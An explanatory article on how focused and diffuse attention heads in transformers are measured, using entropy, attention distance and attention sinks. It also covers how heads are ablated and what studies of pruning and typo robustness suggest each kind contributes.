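# Focused and diffuse attention heads, and what each contributes to robustness

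## What do attention heads do, and how is their part in robustness tested?

Almost every current language model is a transformer, a kind of neural network in which units called attention heads carry information from one place in a text to another. At the word "it", for instance, a head can bring in information about the noun that "it" stands for. A focused head draws almost all its information from one or a few places, while a diffuse head draws a little from each of many. Real text contains typing errors, missing words and stray passages, and a model is robust to these if it still gives the right answer. Researchers have not settled which kind of head contributes more to robustness. They mostly test this by disabling heads and measuring how much worse the model performs, so the results depend a good deal on what a head computes and how they disable it.

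### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

Language models process text as tokens, which are pieces from a fixed vocabulary, rather than letter by letter. A program called a tokenizer cuts the text into these tokens. A common word is usually one token, and a longer word may be several. In an example from the Transformer Circuits Thread, a series of online articles about the inner workings of language models, "interpretability" becomes "interpret" and "ability", and the year 1776 becomes "1" and "776".

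The model turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) that encodes the token and its position. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that researchers still use because it is easy to analyze, has 12 layers with 12 heads each. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) describes the model as a loop over its layers. In each layer, every head adds its output to the vector at each position, and then the MLP, a unit that processes each position separately, adds its own. The running total at a position is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the total at the final position into a probability for every possible next token.

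The heads in a layer work in parallel. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, say this is why researchers can disable one head and leave the others running. But disabling a head changes the input to the layers above, because they all read from the same running total.

### How a head divides its attention

For every token, a head multiplies the residual-stream vector by three learned matrices to get the token's query, key and value. The queries and keys determine which tokens the head takes information from, and the values are that information.

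To update the tenth token of a text, the head takes the dot product of that token's query with the key of each token it can draw on. (A dot product multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results, so it is large when they point the same way.) The head divides each dot product by √d, where d is the number of entries in a key, because longer vectors tend to give larger dot products. A function called softmax turns the resulting scores into weights, and the head adds up the values in those proportions. For all tokens at once:

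Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V

Here Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values, one row per token. Softmax replaces each score s with eˢ and divides it by the sum of all the eˢ for the same receiving token. The resulting weights are never negative and sum to 1, so a head can attend more to one token only by attending less to others. In GPT-style models a token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens, so the tenth token has ten weights. Their average is 0.1 however the head distributes its attention, as Aoyama and Wilcox (2025) point out in *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*.

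At that tenth token, a focused head, A, could put a weight of 0.91 on token 2 and 0.01 on each of the other nine tokens. Head B, which is as diffuse as a head can be, would put 0.1 on each of the ten. Head A's weights arise when token 2 has a score about 4.5 higher than the rest (e to the power 4.5 is about 90), and head B's arise when all ten scores are equal. The weights depend only on the differences between scores. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) uses this fact to shift all of a head's scores by a constant without changing its weights. Most real heads fall between A and B, and researchers use entropy and similar measures to place them.

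Suppose a typo damages token 2. Head A then takes 91% of its mixture from a bad value, and head B takes 10%. If the typo is in token 7 instead, the shares are 1% and 10%. Which head is safer depends on where the typo is, and token 2 may also hold the one clue the model needs to interpret a typo elsewhere. Does a model that copes with damaged text depend more on heads like A or heads like B?

The weights alone cannot answer this, because they leave out what the head copies. Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Intrusion Pathway*, write a head's addition to the residual stream as

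o = Σₚ αₚ W_O W_V xₚ

where αₚ is the weight on position p, xₚ is the residual-stream vector there, W_V is the matrix that makes values and W_O is a further matrix that fits the result back into the stream. Two heads with identical weights and different matrices add quite different things.

### The kinds of corruption

Experimenters damage the input on purpose, in ways that ought to leave the right answer unchanged. The main ones look like this on an invented sentence, "the young swan swims home":

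| Corruption | Example | What it disturbs |
|---|---|---|
| Inserted letter | the youneg swan swims home | Spelling, and usually the division into tokens |
| Swapped letters | the yuong swan swims home | The same |
| Replaced token | the young tariff swims home | The identity of one token |
| Shuffled order | swan the swims young home | Word order |
| Deleted word | the young swims home | Content, and the length of the text |
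| Irrelevant text | Computers are useful. The young swan swims home | Nothing in the sentence itself |
| Image noise or blur | Random specks, or smeared edges | The content of image patches |

The last row applies to vision transformers, which cut a picture into patches and treat each patch as a token. Noise and blur change what is in the patches but not how many there are.

Robustness tests alter the input text in several ways. Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Perturbations Propagate*, replace letters at random or with neighbouring keyboard letters, and replace words at random or with synonyms. Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, shuffle the letters inside words, delete words, replace words with function words, and insert irrelevant sentences between the original ones. *Word Form Matters* (2025) also shuffles the letters inside words.

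Studies disagree about which kind of text corruption harms language models most. Chan and colleagues scored GPT-2 by its average error in predicting the next token (the negative log-likelihood, where lower is better). The score was 3.92 on clean text, 6.10 with 5% of characters replaced, 4.81 with 5% of tokens replaced, and 4.37 with a shuffled stretch covering 5% of the text. Garg and Beck tested five newer models on question answering and found almost the reverse order. Deleted and replaced words did the most harm, followed by scrambled spelling and then irrelevant sentences. Part of the difference may come from how the corruption rates are defined. If each character has a 5% chance of replacement, about 23% of five-letter words contain at least one wrong letter, whereas a 5% token rate replaces only one token in twenty.

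### What a typo does to the tokens

Tokenization is another part of the explanation. *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "young", which is a single token. A stray "e" turns it into "youneg", which is not in the vocabulary, so the tokenizer splits it into "you" and "neg". Neither piece is related to youth, and every later token shifts by one position.

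Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026), in *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, measured the effect with five families of tokenizer. At a corruption rate of 10%, changing one character altered 2.7 to 3.7 tokens, while deleting a whole word altered only 1.0 to 1.7. They also compared a model that reads single characters with three that read ordinary tokens, all trained the same way. With a tenth of the characters replaced, the character model kept 70% of its clean score on a sentence-similarity test, and the others kept 49% to 55%. Much of the harm from a typo therefore occurs before any attention head processes the text. Token counts do not explain all of the harm, because among edits that changed equally many tokens, a word edit still moved the model's representation about three times as far as a character edit.

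The extra token makes it harder to study how a misspelling affects a head. A head that spreads its attention evenly gives each token a weight of 0.1 when there are ten tokens and about 0.09 when there are eleven, so its weights change even if the misspelling itself has no effect on it. To control for this, Tsuji and colleagues add a third set of inputs, which are spelled correctly but split into tokens in an unusual way. They compare the misspelled "a / you / neg / swan" with both "a / y / oung / swan" and the ordinary version. The first two have the same number of tokens, so the number of tokens cannot explain any difference between them.

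### Ways of disabling a head

Ablation means disabling part of a model to see what it loses. In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel (2019) found that a large percentage of heads could be removed from trained models with little effect on performance. A small loss does not prove that a head did nothing, because later components can partly compensate for its removal (self-repair). The result also depends on the ablation method, because the common methods remove different things.

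The simplest way to test a head's contribution is to set its output to zero. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) splits that output into two parts, an average over many reference texts and a deviation that depends on the current text. Zeroing removes both. *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers* (2024) points out that this can mislead when a head adds much the same vector every time, because later layers have come to depend on that vector. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) adds that zeroing even an irrelevant head can give useful components in later layers inputs outside their normal range.

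Mean ablation replaces the head's output with its average output, so the model loses only the part that depends on the text. The results can be close to those of zeroing the output. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) applied both methods to the five heads in Llama-3.1-8B that mattered most for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Zeroing lowered the score by 40.6 percentage points and mean ablation lowered it by 36.3. The methods do not always agree, and *Thinking Sparks!* chose zeroing because mean ablation often barely distinguished one group of heads from another. Mean ablation may also remove less from diffuse heads than from focused ones, because a mixture of many tokens probably varies less from text to text than a single token does.

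The problem is easier to see with uniform attention, where the head keeps its values but gives every available token the same weight. Garg and Beck disable heads this way, though they confusingly call it mean ablation. Head A would lose its preference for token 2, which was all that made it distinctive. Head B would not change, because its weights were already uniform. A study that used only this method would tend to find focused heads more important, whether or not they were.

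A paper's wording can be unclear about which of these methods it used. Tsuji and colleagues write that they set a head's "attention scores" to 0. Setting the scores to zero before the softmax would produce uniform attention, while setting the weights to zero after it would produce no output from the head. Elsewhere they use "attention scores" for numbers that sum to 1, so they presumably mean the weights after the softmax.

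Ablation with frozen attention patterns takes two runs. In the method from *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), the first run records the attention weights of every head. The second run zeroes the output of one head and forces all the others to use their recorded weights. This removes the content that the head supplied to later layers but preserves its influence on where later heads attend, so the method will miss the contribution of a head that helps mainly by steering later heads to the right token. Aoyama and Wilcox tried zeroing with and without frozen patterns and got similar results.

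Chan and colleagues work in the opposite direction, using activation patching. They run the model on the damaged text, replace one head's output with its output on the clean text, and measure how much of the damage goes away. The two texts must line up token for token, so they use the method only when the damage consists of replaced tokens or shuffled order.

### Why one needs clean inputs and random heads

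Suppose someone disables three heads, gives the model misspelt questions and sees its accuracy fall by 12 percentage points. Are these the heads that make it robust? The figures below are invented and show the percentage of questions answered correctly.

| Heads disabled | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, corrupted | Loss, clean | Loss, corrupted | Corruption-specific effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
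| None | 90 | 70 | | | |
| Three heads, group X | 78 | 58 | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Three heads, group Y | 89 | 60 | 1 | 10 | 9 |
| Three random heads | 88 | 67 | 2 | 3 | 1 |

The corruption-specific effect of a group of heads is the drop in performance from removing it on corrupted inputs, minus the drop on clean ones. Only group Y stands out by this measure. Removing group X hurts performance on corrupted questions more than removing group Y does, but it hurts just as much when the spelling is perfect. The heads in group X are generally useful, perhaps because they find the subject of the question, but that does not make them a source of robustness.

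The subtraction has two weaknesses. Twelve points are 13% of the clean accuracy but 17% of the corrupted accuracy, so removing group X does slightly more proportional harm on corrupted text. And if corruption has already brought a model close to guessing, no ablation can lower its accuracy much further.

The random heads provide a baseline for the effect of disabling any three heads. This effect varies and is not always small. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* reports that removing five random heads from Llama-3.1-8B lowered performance by 6.0% on GSM8K, with a standard deviation of 5.8, but by only 0.2% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. A loss of 5% on GSM8K would therefore be no evidence that the disabled heads were special. Measuring this variation requires several random draws, preferably from the same layers as the heads under test.

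Published experiments meet these conditions unevenly. In *Input Perturbations Propagate Differently*, emilyzfliu (2026) disabled heads of GPT-2 one at a time on corrupted text and treated changes of up to 0.15% as neutral, but reported no results for random heads, so it is hard to tell how often an arbitrary head would fall outside that range. Tsuji and colleagues disabled both random heads and typo heads (those whose concentration of attention changes most when a typo is present), on clean and misspelt inputs, but ran each experiment only once.

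## How is a focused head told apart from a diffuse one?

Researchers need a rule for telling a model's focused heads from its diffuse ones before they can disable either kind, but no rule is standard. Some papers measure how evenly a head spreads its attention, while others measure how far back it attends. Papers also define "local head" in several ways. Depending on the rule, the same head can count as local in one paper and long-range in another.

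### How evenly a head spreads its attention

The most common starting point is Shannon entropy, a measure of spread from information theory. For one receiving token that divides its attention among n tokens, with weights p₁ to pₙ, it is

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Entropy is 0 when a single token has all the weight, and it reaches its maximum, ln n, when all n tokens have equal weight. At the tenth token of a text, head A has a weight of 0.91 on token 2 and 0.01 on each of the other nine, which gives an entropy of 0.50 nats (the unit when the logarithm is natural). Head B has 0.1 on every token, which gives ln 10, or 2.30 nats. The nine weights of 0.01 make up only 9% of head A's attention but contribute more than four fifths of its entropy. Entropy is sensitive to long tails of small weights, which causes problems in long texts.

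Dividing the entropy by its maximum, ln n, gives the normalised attention entropy, which is 0.22 for head A and 1 for head B. Another measure of concentration is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from uniform attention, which equals ln n − H and is 1.80 for head A and 0 for head B. Dividing this by its maximum, also ln n, gives 0.78 and 0, or 1 minus the normalised entropies. Papers that report either normalised measure therefore give the same information, but a more focused head has a higher divergence and a lower entropy.

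The effective number of tokens, 1/Σpᵢ², is easier to picture. It is 1/0.829, or about 1.2, for head A and exactly 10 for head B. In *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness*, Ostmeier, Axelrod and colleagues (2026) use a related measure, 1 − Σpᵢ², which is 0.17 for head A and 0.90 for head B. They show that it also measures how readily a head's weights would shift if its scores changed a little. *Representative Attention For Vision Transformers* (2026) instead defines the effective number as e raised to the power of the entropy. This formula also gives 10 for head B, but it gives 1.6 for head A instead of 1.2, because squaring makes small weights almost disappear while entropy still counts them. Effective numbers from two papers are therefore comparable only if both use the same formula.

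### How far a head reaches

None of these measures depends on where the tokens are. If head A's weight of 0.91 were on token 9 instead of token 2, every figure above would stay the same. Attention distance does take position into account. It is the average number of steps from the receiving token back to the tokens it attends to, weighted by attention. Token 2 is eight steps back from token 10, so head A's distance is 0.91 × 8, plus 0.01 × 37 for the other tokens, which makes 7.65. Head B's distance is the plain average of the numbers from 0 to 9, or 4.5, so in this example the focused head attends further back than the diffuse one.

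Heads C and D are also invented. Head C is the same as head A except that its large weight is on token 9. Head D divides its attention equally among the five most recent tokens, including the receiving token.

| Measure, at the tenth token | Head A | Head B | Head C | Head D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 0.91 on token 2, 0.01 on each other | 0.1 on each token | 0.91 on token 9, 0.01 on each other | 0.2 on each of tokens 6 to 10 |
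| Shannon entropy | 0.50 | 2.30 | 0.50 | 1.61 |
| Normalised entropy | 0.22 | 1 | 0.22 | 0.70 |
| Divergence from uniform, as a share of its maximum | 0.78 | 0 | 0.78 | 0.30 |
| Effective number of tokens | 1.2 | 10 | 1.2 | 5 |
| Attention distance | 7.65 | 4.5 | 1.35 | 2 |

Heads A and C have the same spread but very different distances. Heads C and D are both local, but one is focused and the other is fairly diffuse, so an experiment that disabled this small model's "local" heads would remove one of each.

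Santiago Toledo and Martínez (2026), in *Inducing Spatial Locality in Vision Transformers through the Training Protocol*, measured the attention distance and normalised entropy of every head in a small image model. It has eight layers of eight heads and cuts each picture into an 8 × 8 grid of patches. They expressed distance as a fraction of the grid's diagonal and averaged over 5,000 test images. After plain training on CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures in 100 classes, the heads' distances ranged from 0.316 to 0.588 and their entropies from 0.551 to 0.958. Attention spread evenly over the grid would give a distance of about 0.42, so some heads must have favoured distant patches.

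The researchers then trained the model again with three added techniques, and both ranges widened, to 0.008–0.482 for distance and 0.047–0.975 for entropy. One head in the first layer now attended almost entirely to a patch and its immediate neighbours. In further runs, the researchers traced the short distances to CutMix, which pastes a rectangle of one training picture into another. The most local head had a distance of 0.024 or less in every version trained with CutMix and at least 0.210 in every version trained without it.

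In one of those runs, the two measures moved in opposite directions. Adding only AutoAugment, which alters the training pictures' shapes and colours, lowered the shortest distance from 0.316 to 0.254 but raised the lowest entropy from 0.551 to 0.763, so the most focused head was less focused than before. Still, when Santiago Toledo and Martínez plotted the heads of the fully modified model by distance and entropy, those with short distances mostly had low entropies too. This is partly because few patches lie within a very short distance, so a head that attends only to those patches cannot be diffuse, whereas one that attends farther away can be focused or diffuse. The model has only 2.4 million parameters, and the researchers trained each version once, so the exact ranges could well differ in another run.

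For language models, spread may be the more informative of the two. *ProxyAttn* (2025) compared the heads of a Llama model on texts of about 8,000 tokens. The heads largely gave the most attention to the same tokens, particularly in the deeper layers. They differed mainly in whether they also gave substantial weight to many other tokens.

### How studies sort heads into groups

The vocabulary dates back to Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?* They examined the 144 heads of BERT, an early language model in which a token can attend to tokens before and after it, on 1,000 Wikipedia passages of up to 128 tokens. Four heads put more than half of their attention on the previous token, and five did so on the next token. Under the heading "Focused vs Broad Attention", they also computed each head's average entropy. The broadest heads were mostly in the lower layers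 and typically gave no word more than 10% of their attention. When every weight is at most 0.1, the effective number of tokens is at least 10, so these heads were at least as diffuse as head B in absolute terms.

Clark and colleagues also found heads with recognisable functions. In one, direct objects attended to their verbs, and the most-attended word was the correct one 86.8% of the time. For words that were not nouns, the head mostly attended to [SEP], a marker that separates stretches of text. They suspected that this was a way of doing nothing. The head's entropy would be low in both cases, so entropy cannot show whether the head is linking an object to its verb or attending to [SEP].

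Later researchers had a practical reason to sort heads. A head that needs only recent text saves memory and time, because the model can drop the older keys and values for it. Ghaddar, Kobyzev and colleagues (2026), in *BOSCH*, restricted some of the heads in Qwen3 models to the latest 1,024 tokens and compared ways to choose them. They adapted two scores from the work on BERT:

- The share of a head's attention that falls inside the window. With a window of five tokens, this would be 5% for head A, 50% for head B, 95% for head C and 100% for head D.
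- The lag of the attention peak, which is the number of steps from the last token of the answer back to the token with the largest weight. It would be 8 for head A and 1 for head C. Head B has no peak, so its lag means nothing.

The model had to find facts planted in texts of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens. The unrestricted 8-billion-parameter model scored 99.1. With a quarter of its heads restricted, it scored 95.8 when the heads were chosen by window share and 98.0 when they were chosen by peak lag. With three quarters restricted, the scores fell to 22.6 and 13.0 respectively. The researchers' own method, BOSCH, scored 72.7 at that level. It tries restricting different combinations of heads and keeps the combinations that do the least harm.

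Ghaddar and colleagues conclude that the older scores transfer poorly to current language models. That seems right for large groups of heads, and for the smallest model, where the peak lag failed even when only a quarter of the heads had to be local. But at that same share, the peak lag was the best of the six ready-made scores in the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models. It apparently identifies only the clearest local heads.

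Ghaddar and colleagues also found that BOSCH's choice of local heads changed with the number of heads it restricted, which makes it hard to draw up a fixed list. When BOSCH went from restricting a quarter of the heads to restricting half, 26% to 30% of the heads in the smaller set were missing from the larger one. Across all the steps they tried, turnover was between 26% and 44% of the maximum possible. They attribute this to interactions between heads, because restricting some heads changes what the others do. Some of the turnover may also be noise, because the search ran only about a hundred trials per layer at each stage.

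Li, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Illuminates LLM Reasoning*, sort heads by attention distance. They ran Qwen3-4B-Base on school mathematics problems, averaged each head's distance over the tokens of the model's answers, and classed the lowest 30% of heads as local and the highest 30% as global. They chose these proportions, so any model ranked this way would have 30% local heads. The local heads attended to nearby tokens within a phrase and looked further back when a new phrase began. The global heads concentrated on a small set of tokens, such as intermediate results, that many later tokens attended to. The global heads seem more like head A than head B because they are long-range but selective.

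However, a head can change groups from one token to the next. In *Unveiling Simplicities of Attention*, Donhauser, Arnal and colleagues (2025) label every head again for each token the model generates. A head counts as local for that token if at least 60% of its attention falls on the 112 most recent tokens or the first 16 tokens of the text. In Llama 3-8B, some heads were local more than 95% of the time, others less than half, and the rest switched back and forth.

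The researchers then limited the local heads to those 128 tokens and checked whether the model got worse. They could treat up to 60% of heads as local without harm when each head had one permanent label, and up to 90% when heads were relabelled for each token. Heads counted this way can do without the middle of a long text, but they may still attend to it. When the question was unrelated to the text before it, nearly all heads outside the first layer were local. Even so, ranking the heads by how often they were local gave much the same order from task to task. A head's tendency to be local is therefore fairly stable, but it is a poor guide to what the head does at any one word.

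### Attention sinks

Donhauser and colleagues include the first 16 tokens in the local window because of attention sinks, which are tokens that receive a lot of attention but contribute little information. In GPT-style models the sink is usually the first token, and [SEP] plays much the same role in BERT. Clark and colleagues found that over half of BERT's attention in layers 6 to 10 went to [SEP], whereas evenly spread attention would give about 1/64 to a token that occurs twice in 128.

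Sinks distort every measure in the table above. Suppose a fifth head, E, puts 0.82 on token 1 and 0.02 on each of the other nine tokens. Its normalised entropy is 0.38 and its effective number of tokens is 1.5, so it looks focused. But if token 1 contributes nothing, head E passes on only an even mixture of the other nine tokens, with a small total weight. Leaving out token 1 and rescaling the remaining weights to sum to 1 raises the normalised entropy to 1 and the effective number to 9, and reduces the distance from 8.1 to 4. Head E is therefore classed as focused and long-range if token 1 is included, but as diffuse with a middling reach if it is left out.

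For the same reason, two papers can put the same head in opposite groups. The distance formula of Li and colleagues treats the first token like any other, so a head that attends mostly to that token, the attention sink, appears to have the longest possible range. Donhauser and colleagues would call the same head local.

*Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) gives a formal reason for rescaling. If the first token's value vector is close to zero, a head's output is approximately

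output ≈ (1 − weight on the sink) × (rescaled mixture of the other tokens)

The weight on the sink then sets the scale, and the second factor gives the pattern of attention. For head E, the scale is 0.18 and the pattern is uniform.

*Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) identifies heads with attention sinks by measuring the average attention that the first token receives from all positions in the text. This score should be computed on long texts, because early tokens have few others to attend to. Even a perfectly diffuse head would score 0.29 over ten tokens, but less than 0.01 over 1,000. The score also misses sinks that move away from the first token. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) therefore reports entropy as well, which is near zero when a model puts nearly all its attention on one position, wherever that position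 is. But low entropy does not distinguish a sink from a token that the model's output depends on. Separately, sinks may limit how far errors spread.

### Text length and averaging

Entropy and normalised entropy can change with text length even when a head behaves the same. Suppose head A is given 1,000 tokens and puts 0.91 of its attention on one of them, with the remaining 0.09 divided evenly among the other 999. Its entropy rises from 0.50 to 0.92, as if it had become more diffuse, while its normalised entropy falls from 0.22 to 0.13, as if it had become more focused. Its effective number stays at 1.2. Similarly, a head that divides its attention equally among ten tokens has a normalised entropy of 1 in a ten-token text and 0.33 in a text of 1,000.

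The problem is smaller for typos but remains, because one extra token raises the maximum entropy of a ten-token text by about 4%.

Papers handle length in different ways. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (2026) divides entropy by the logarithm of the number of visible tokens and checks the results with two alternative measures, one restricted to the largest weights and the other to the first 256 positions. *Integral Transformer* (2025) measures entropy only at the last token of a text, which can attend to the most tokens. This avoids mixing positions that can attend to many tokens with positions that can attend to very few, but a head whose behavior changes from word to word may be atypical at the last one. Li and colleagues clip distances when they follow attention from token to token, so a token beyond the window is treated as if it were at the window's edge.

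Averaging attention patterns before computing entropy can make a focused head look diffuse. Suppose a head puts all its attention on token 2 in one text and all of it on token 7 in another, so its entropy is 0 in both. The entropy of the averaged pattern is 0.69, the same as for a head that always divides its attention equally between two tokens. With ten texts and ten different targets, the head would appear to spread its attention evenly over ten tokens. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026), a study of a transformer for tables of data, points out that this error can only make a head look more diffuse. Entropy is a concave function, so the entropy of an average is never lower than the average of the entropies. Computing entropy for each token in each text and averaging afterwards avoids the error. Attention distance does not have this problem, because it is a plain weighted sum.

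Some papers deliberately average attention weights before measuring how spread out they are. *Representative Attention For Vision Transformers* has image patches exchange information through 49 intermediate vectors and reports that the effective number in use is 20 in one step and 37 in the other. It averages the weights over all the patches of an image before computing those numbers, so they measure how many of the 49 vectors are in use overall, not how widely a single patch spreads its attention. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* averages over all the heads in a layer before computing the entropy, so its figures describe layers, and a layer of focused heads with different targets would appear diffuse.

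### The size of the value vectors

All the measures so far use only the weights and ignore the vectors that a head copies, which differ in length. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed measuring the length of each token's weighted vector,

‖α f(x)‖

where α is the attention weight and f(x) is the token's vector after the head's value and output matrices have transformed it. A large weight on a very short vector then counts for little.

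The correction can change a head's classification. Suppose that in head A the transformed vector of token 2 is a tenth as long as the others. Token 2 then contributes 0.091 and each of the other tokens 0.01, so its share of the total falls from 91% to about 50%. With these shares, the normalised entropy rises from 0.22 to 0.78 and the effective number of tokens from 1.2 to 3.6.

BERT contains cases of this kind. Kobayashi and colleagues repeated Clark and colleagues' analysis on the same Wikipedia data. The separators, the special token at the start and the punctuation marks had large weights, as before, but their weighted vectors were generally short. The more attention [SEP] received, the shorter its vector tended to be (a rank correlation of −0.69 between weight and length). For ordinary words the correlation was only −0.06. This supports the older guess that attending to [SEP] is a way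 of doing nothing, and it means that BERT's attention to special tokens had made some heads look more focused than their output was. Frequent words also had shorter vectors (a rank correlation of 0.75 between length and rarity), while their weights showed no such pattern.

A vector's direction matters as well as its length, because two long vectors that point in opposite directions cancel out. In *Contribution Weights*, Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026) multiply the attention weight by the length of the token's vector relative to the output, and by the cosine of the angle between that vector and the output. The cosine is negative when the token's vector points against the rest of the mixture.

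They compared this measure with raw attention weights and two length-based corrections by deleting the value vectors of the tokens that each one ranked highest or lowest. Across four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, their measure best predicted which deletions would do harm, and raw weights did worst. They left the sinks undeleted in the main comparison, so the result does not come merely from recognising that sinks are special. Cunningham and Muça Cirone also dispute that sinks have no effect. In their analysis, the sink's vector points against those of the other tokens and suppresses the small contributions from tokens the head barely attends to. If so, rescaling head E's weights without token 1 leaves out a small effect of the sink on the head's output.

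Studies that sort heads by spread or distance still mostly use the raw weights, which are simpler to compute. Even an accurate measure of focus would not show whether the model needs the head. In *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN*, two heads in the same layer had almost the same normalised entropy, between 0.22 and 0.24. The paper concludes from interventions on them that a head can attend selectively without the prediction depending on it.

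## Which kind of head matters more when the input is clean?

On clean input, removing focused heads tends to do more harm than removing diffuse ones, but there are important exceptions. Much of the evidence is also indirect, because most studies of clean input measured something related to focus, such as attention distance or how much a head's attention weights change from one text to another, rather than focus itself. Robustness experiments need a clean-input baseline because a head can be useful in general without contributing to robustness.

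### The early pruning studies

In 2019 two groups asked how many of its heads a trained translation model needs. Michel and colleagues worked with an English–French model whose encoder, the part that reads the source sentence, has 96 heads. They zeroed these heads one at a time, and only eight of them significantly changed the BLEU score (a measure of overlap with human translations). Four of those changes were improvements. About one head in 96 would pass the significance test by chance. They also removed many heads together, starting with the least important, and could remove 20% of the heads in the whole translation model, or 40% of those in BERT, before performance fell sharply.

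Michel also repeated the single-head test on MTNT, a set of noisy Reddit comments. The effects of removing each head on MTNT and on news text were correlated (above 0.5), so the heads that mattered on clean text tended to matter on noisy text too.

In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) measured how focused a head is by its "confidence", which they defined as its largest attention weight, averaged over tokens and leaving out the end-of-sentence symbol. At the tenth token, head A from the earlier examples would score 0.91 and head B 0.1. They estimated each head's importance separately, by tracing the model's output back through the network to see how much each head contributed.

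A head's confidence matched its importance fairly well. Many of the most important heads attended to the word just before or after, and their largest weight averaged above 0.8. These heads were both focused and local, so the result cannot show which property mattered.

The one clear exception was the most important head in the first layer. Its largest attention weight was low on average, so it was diffuse by this measure, but its attention still peaked on rare words. In a model trained on film subtitles, the peak fell on the rarest token in 66% of the sentences that contained a reasonably uncommon one. A head can therefore spread most of its attention widely and still pick out something the model depends on.

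Voita and colleagues then gave each of the 48 encoder heads a gate and continued training with a penalty for every open gate. With only 10 heads left, the model lost just 0.15 BLEU, and the heads with recognisable functions were removed last. This is a much larger reduction than Michel's 20%, but here the rest of the encoder could adapt. As the number of heads fell, some that had attended to neighbouring words also began to track grammatical relations. The experiment therefore shows how few heads the model needs after retraining, but not how many the original model was using.

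### Spread and distance in speech models

The first study to remove heads by type was *Understanding Self-Attention of Self-Supervised Audio Transformers* (2020), by Yang, Liu and Lee. They used speech models trained on unlabelled recordings, with short slices of sound (frames) as tokens. They gave each head three scores, one for each category, ranked all the heads on each score, and put each head in the category where it ranked highest. They then zeroed the attention weights of the top-ranked heads in each ranking and tested the model on reconstructing the sound, recognising phonemes (the basic sounds of a language) and recognising the speaker.

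| Category | What the score measures | Effect of removing the top-ranked heads |
|---|---|---|
| Global | Average entropy of the attention from each frame | Least harm overall; phoneme recognition improved |
| Vertical | Whether all frames attend to the same few frames | More harm than global heads to speaker recognition; phoneme recognition improved |
| Diagonal | Short attention distance | Large losses on all three tasks after 24 heads |

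The vertical score averages a head's attention over all frames before computing entropy, so it is highest for heads that attend to the same frames each time.

The global score directly measures spread, so the study is fairly good evidence that these models could do without their most diffuse heads. The models did need local attention, but the study is weaker evidence about focused heads, because the diagonal score measures distance rather than spread. Some diagonal heads put almost all their attention on one nearby frame, while others spread it over a block that roughly matched a phoneme.

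The size of a head's largest weight is a poor substitute for entropy. When Yang, Liu and Lee removed the heads with the smallest maximum weights, speaker recognition suffered more than when they removed the heads with the highest entropy. Ranking by maximum weight had discarded useful heads that avoided a particular sound, such as silence. Such a head has lower entropy than a perfectly diffuse one, but it may have no large weight.

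Later speech researchers kept these categories. *Probing self-attention in self-supervised speech models for cross-linguistic differences* (2024) reports that most heads fit them reasonably well, but some, such as "vertical-diagonal" heads, fall in between. In *Input-independent Attention Weights Are Expressive Enough*, Wu, Hsieh and colleagues (2020) asked whether a model needs to compute these patterns anew for each recording. They started from a prepared set of attention weights and got comparable performance with 20% less time for training and inference.

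### Replacing a head's attention with a fixed pattern

The same idea gives the most detailed evidence on diffuse heads in language models. In *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?*, Li, Tai and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 124 million parameters and 144 heads. Halfway through training, they fixed the attention weights of some heads at each head's average over a sample of texts, then continued training. These heads still copied information from the current text, but their attention weights no longer depended on it.

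Fixing the quarter of heads whose attention weights varied least from text to text raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by 0.77%. Fixing the half that varied least raised it by 2.49%.

The chosen heads were mostly diffuse and long-range. Their normalised entropy averaged 0.837, compared with 0.678 for the other heads in the same layers. The chosen heads put 19% of their attention on the latest 64 tokens, while the others put 41% there. Attention sinks do not explain this, because the chosen heads put only 0.023% of their attention on the first token. Among the 118 heads with an average pattern that a simple position-based formula could reproduce, variance and normalised entropy had a rank correlation of −0.798.

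Part of that correlation comes from how the variance score is calculated. Suppose one head puts all its attention on token 2 in one text and all of it on token 7 in another. Its average is 0.5 on each token, and the squared differences from that average add up to 0.5 in each text. Another head divides its attention evenly among tokens 1 to 5 in the first text and tokens 6 to 10 in the second. Its attention moves just as completely, but its squared differences add up to only 0.1 in each text. The score therefore favours diffuse heads, even when their attention depends on the text just as much.

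Li, Tai and colleagues also tried a score that isn't tilted toward diffuse heads, the Kullback–Leibler divergence of a head's weights from their average, which is ln 2 for both heads in the example. Choosing heads by this score gave worse results in all six settings they compared. With a quarter of the heads fixed and texts of 4,096 tokens, perplexity rose by 1.07%, compared with 0.67% for the tilted score. The tilt apparently helped, which suggests that diffuse heads are easier to fix, although the two scores also differ in other ways.

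They also fixed one head at a time, without further training, and measured the immediate harm to performance. Fixing heads with lower variance tended to do less harm. The rank correlation between variance and harm was 0.723, and it fell to 0.543 after controlling for layer and entropy, so stability from text to text matters beyond its link with spread. A rough calculation from these correlations, ignoring layers, gives a correlation of about −0.57 between entropy and harm, so fixing diffuse heads generally did less harm, but with many exceptions. All of these correlations come from a single training run.

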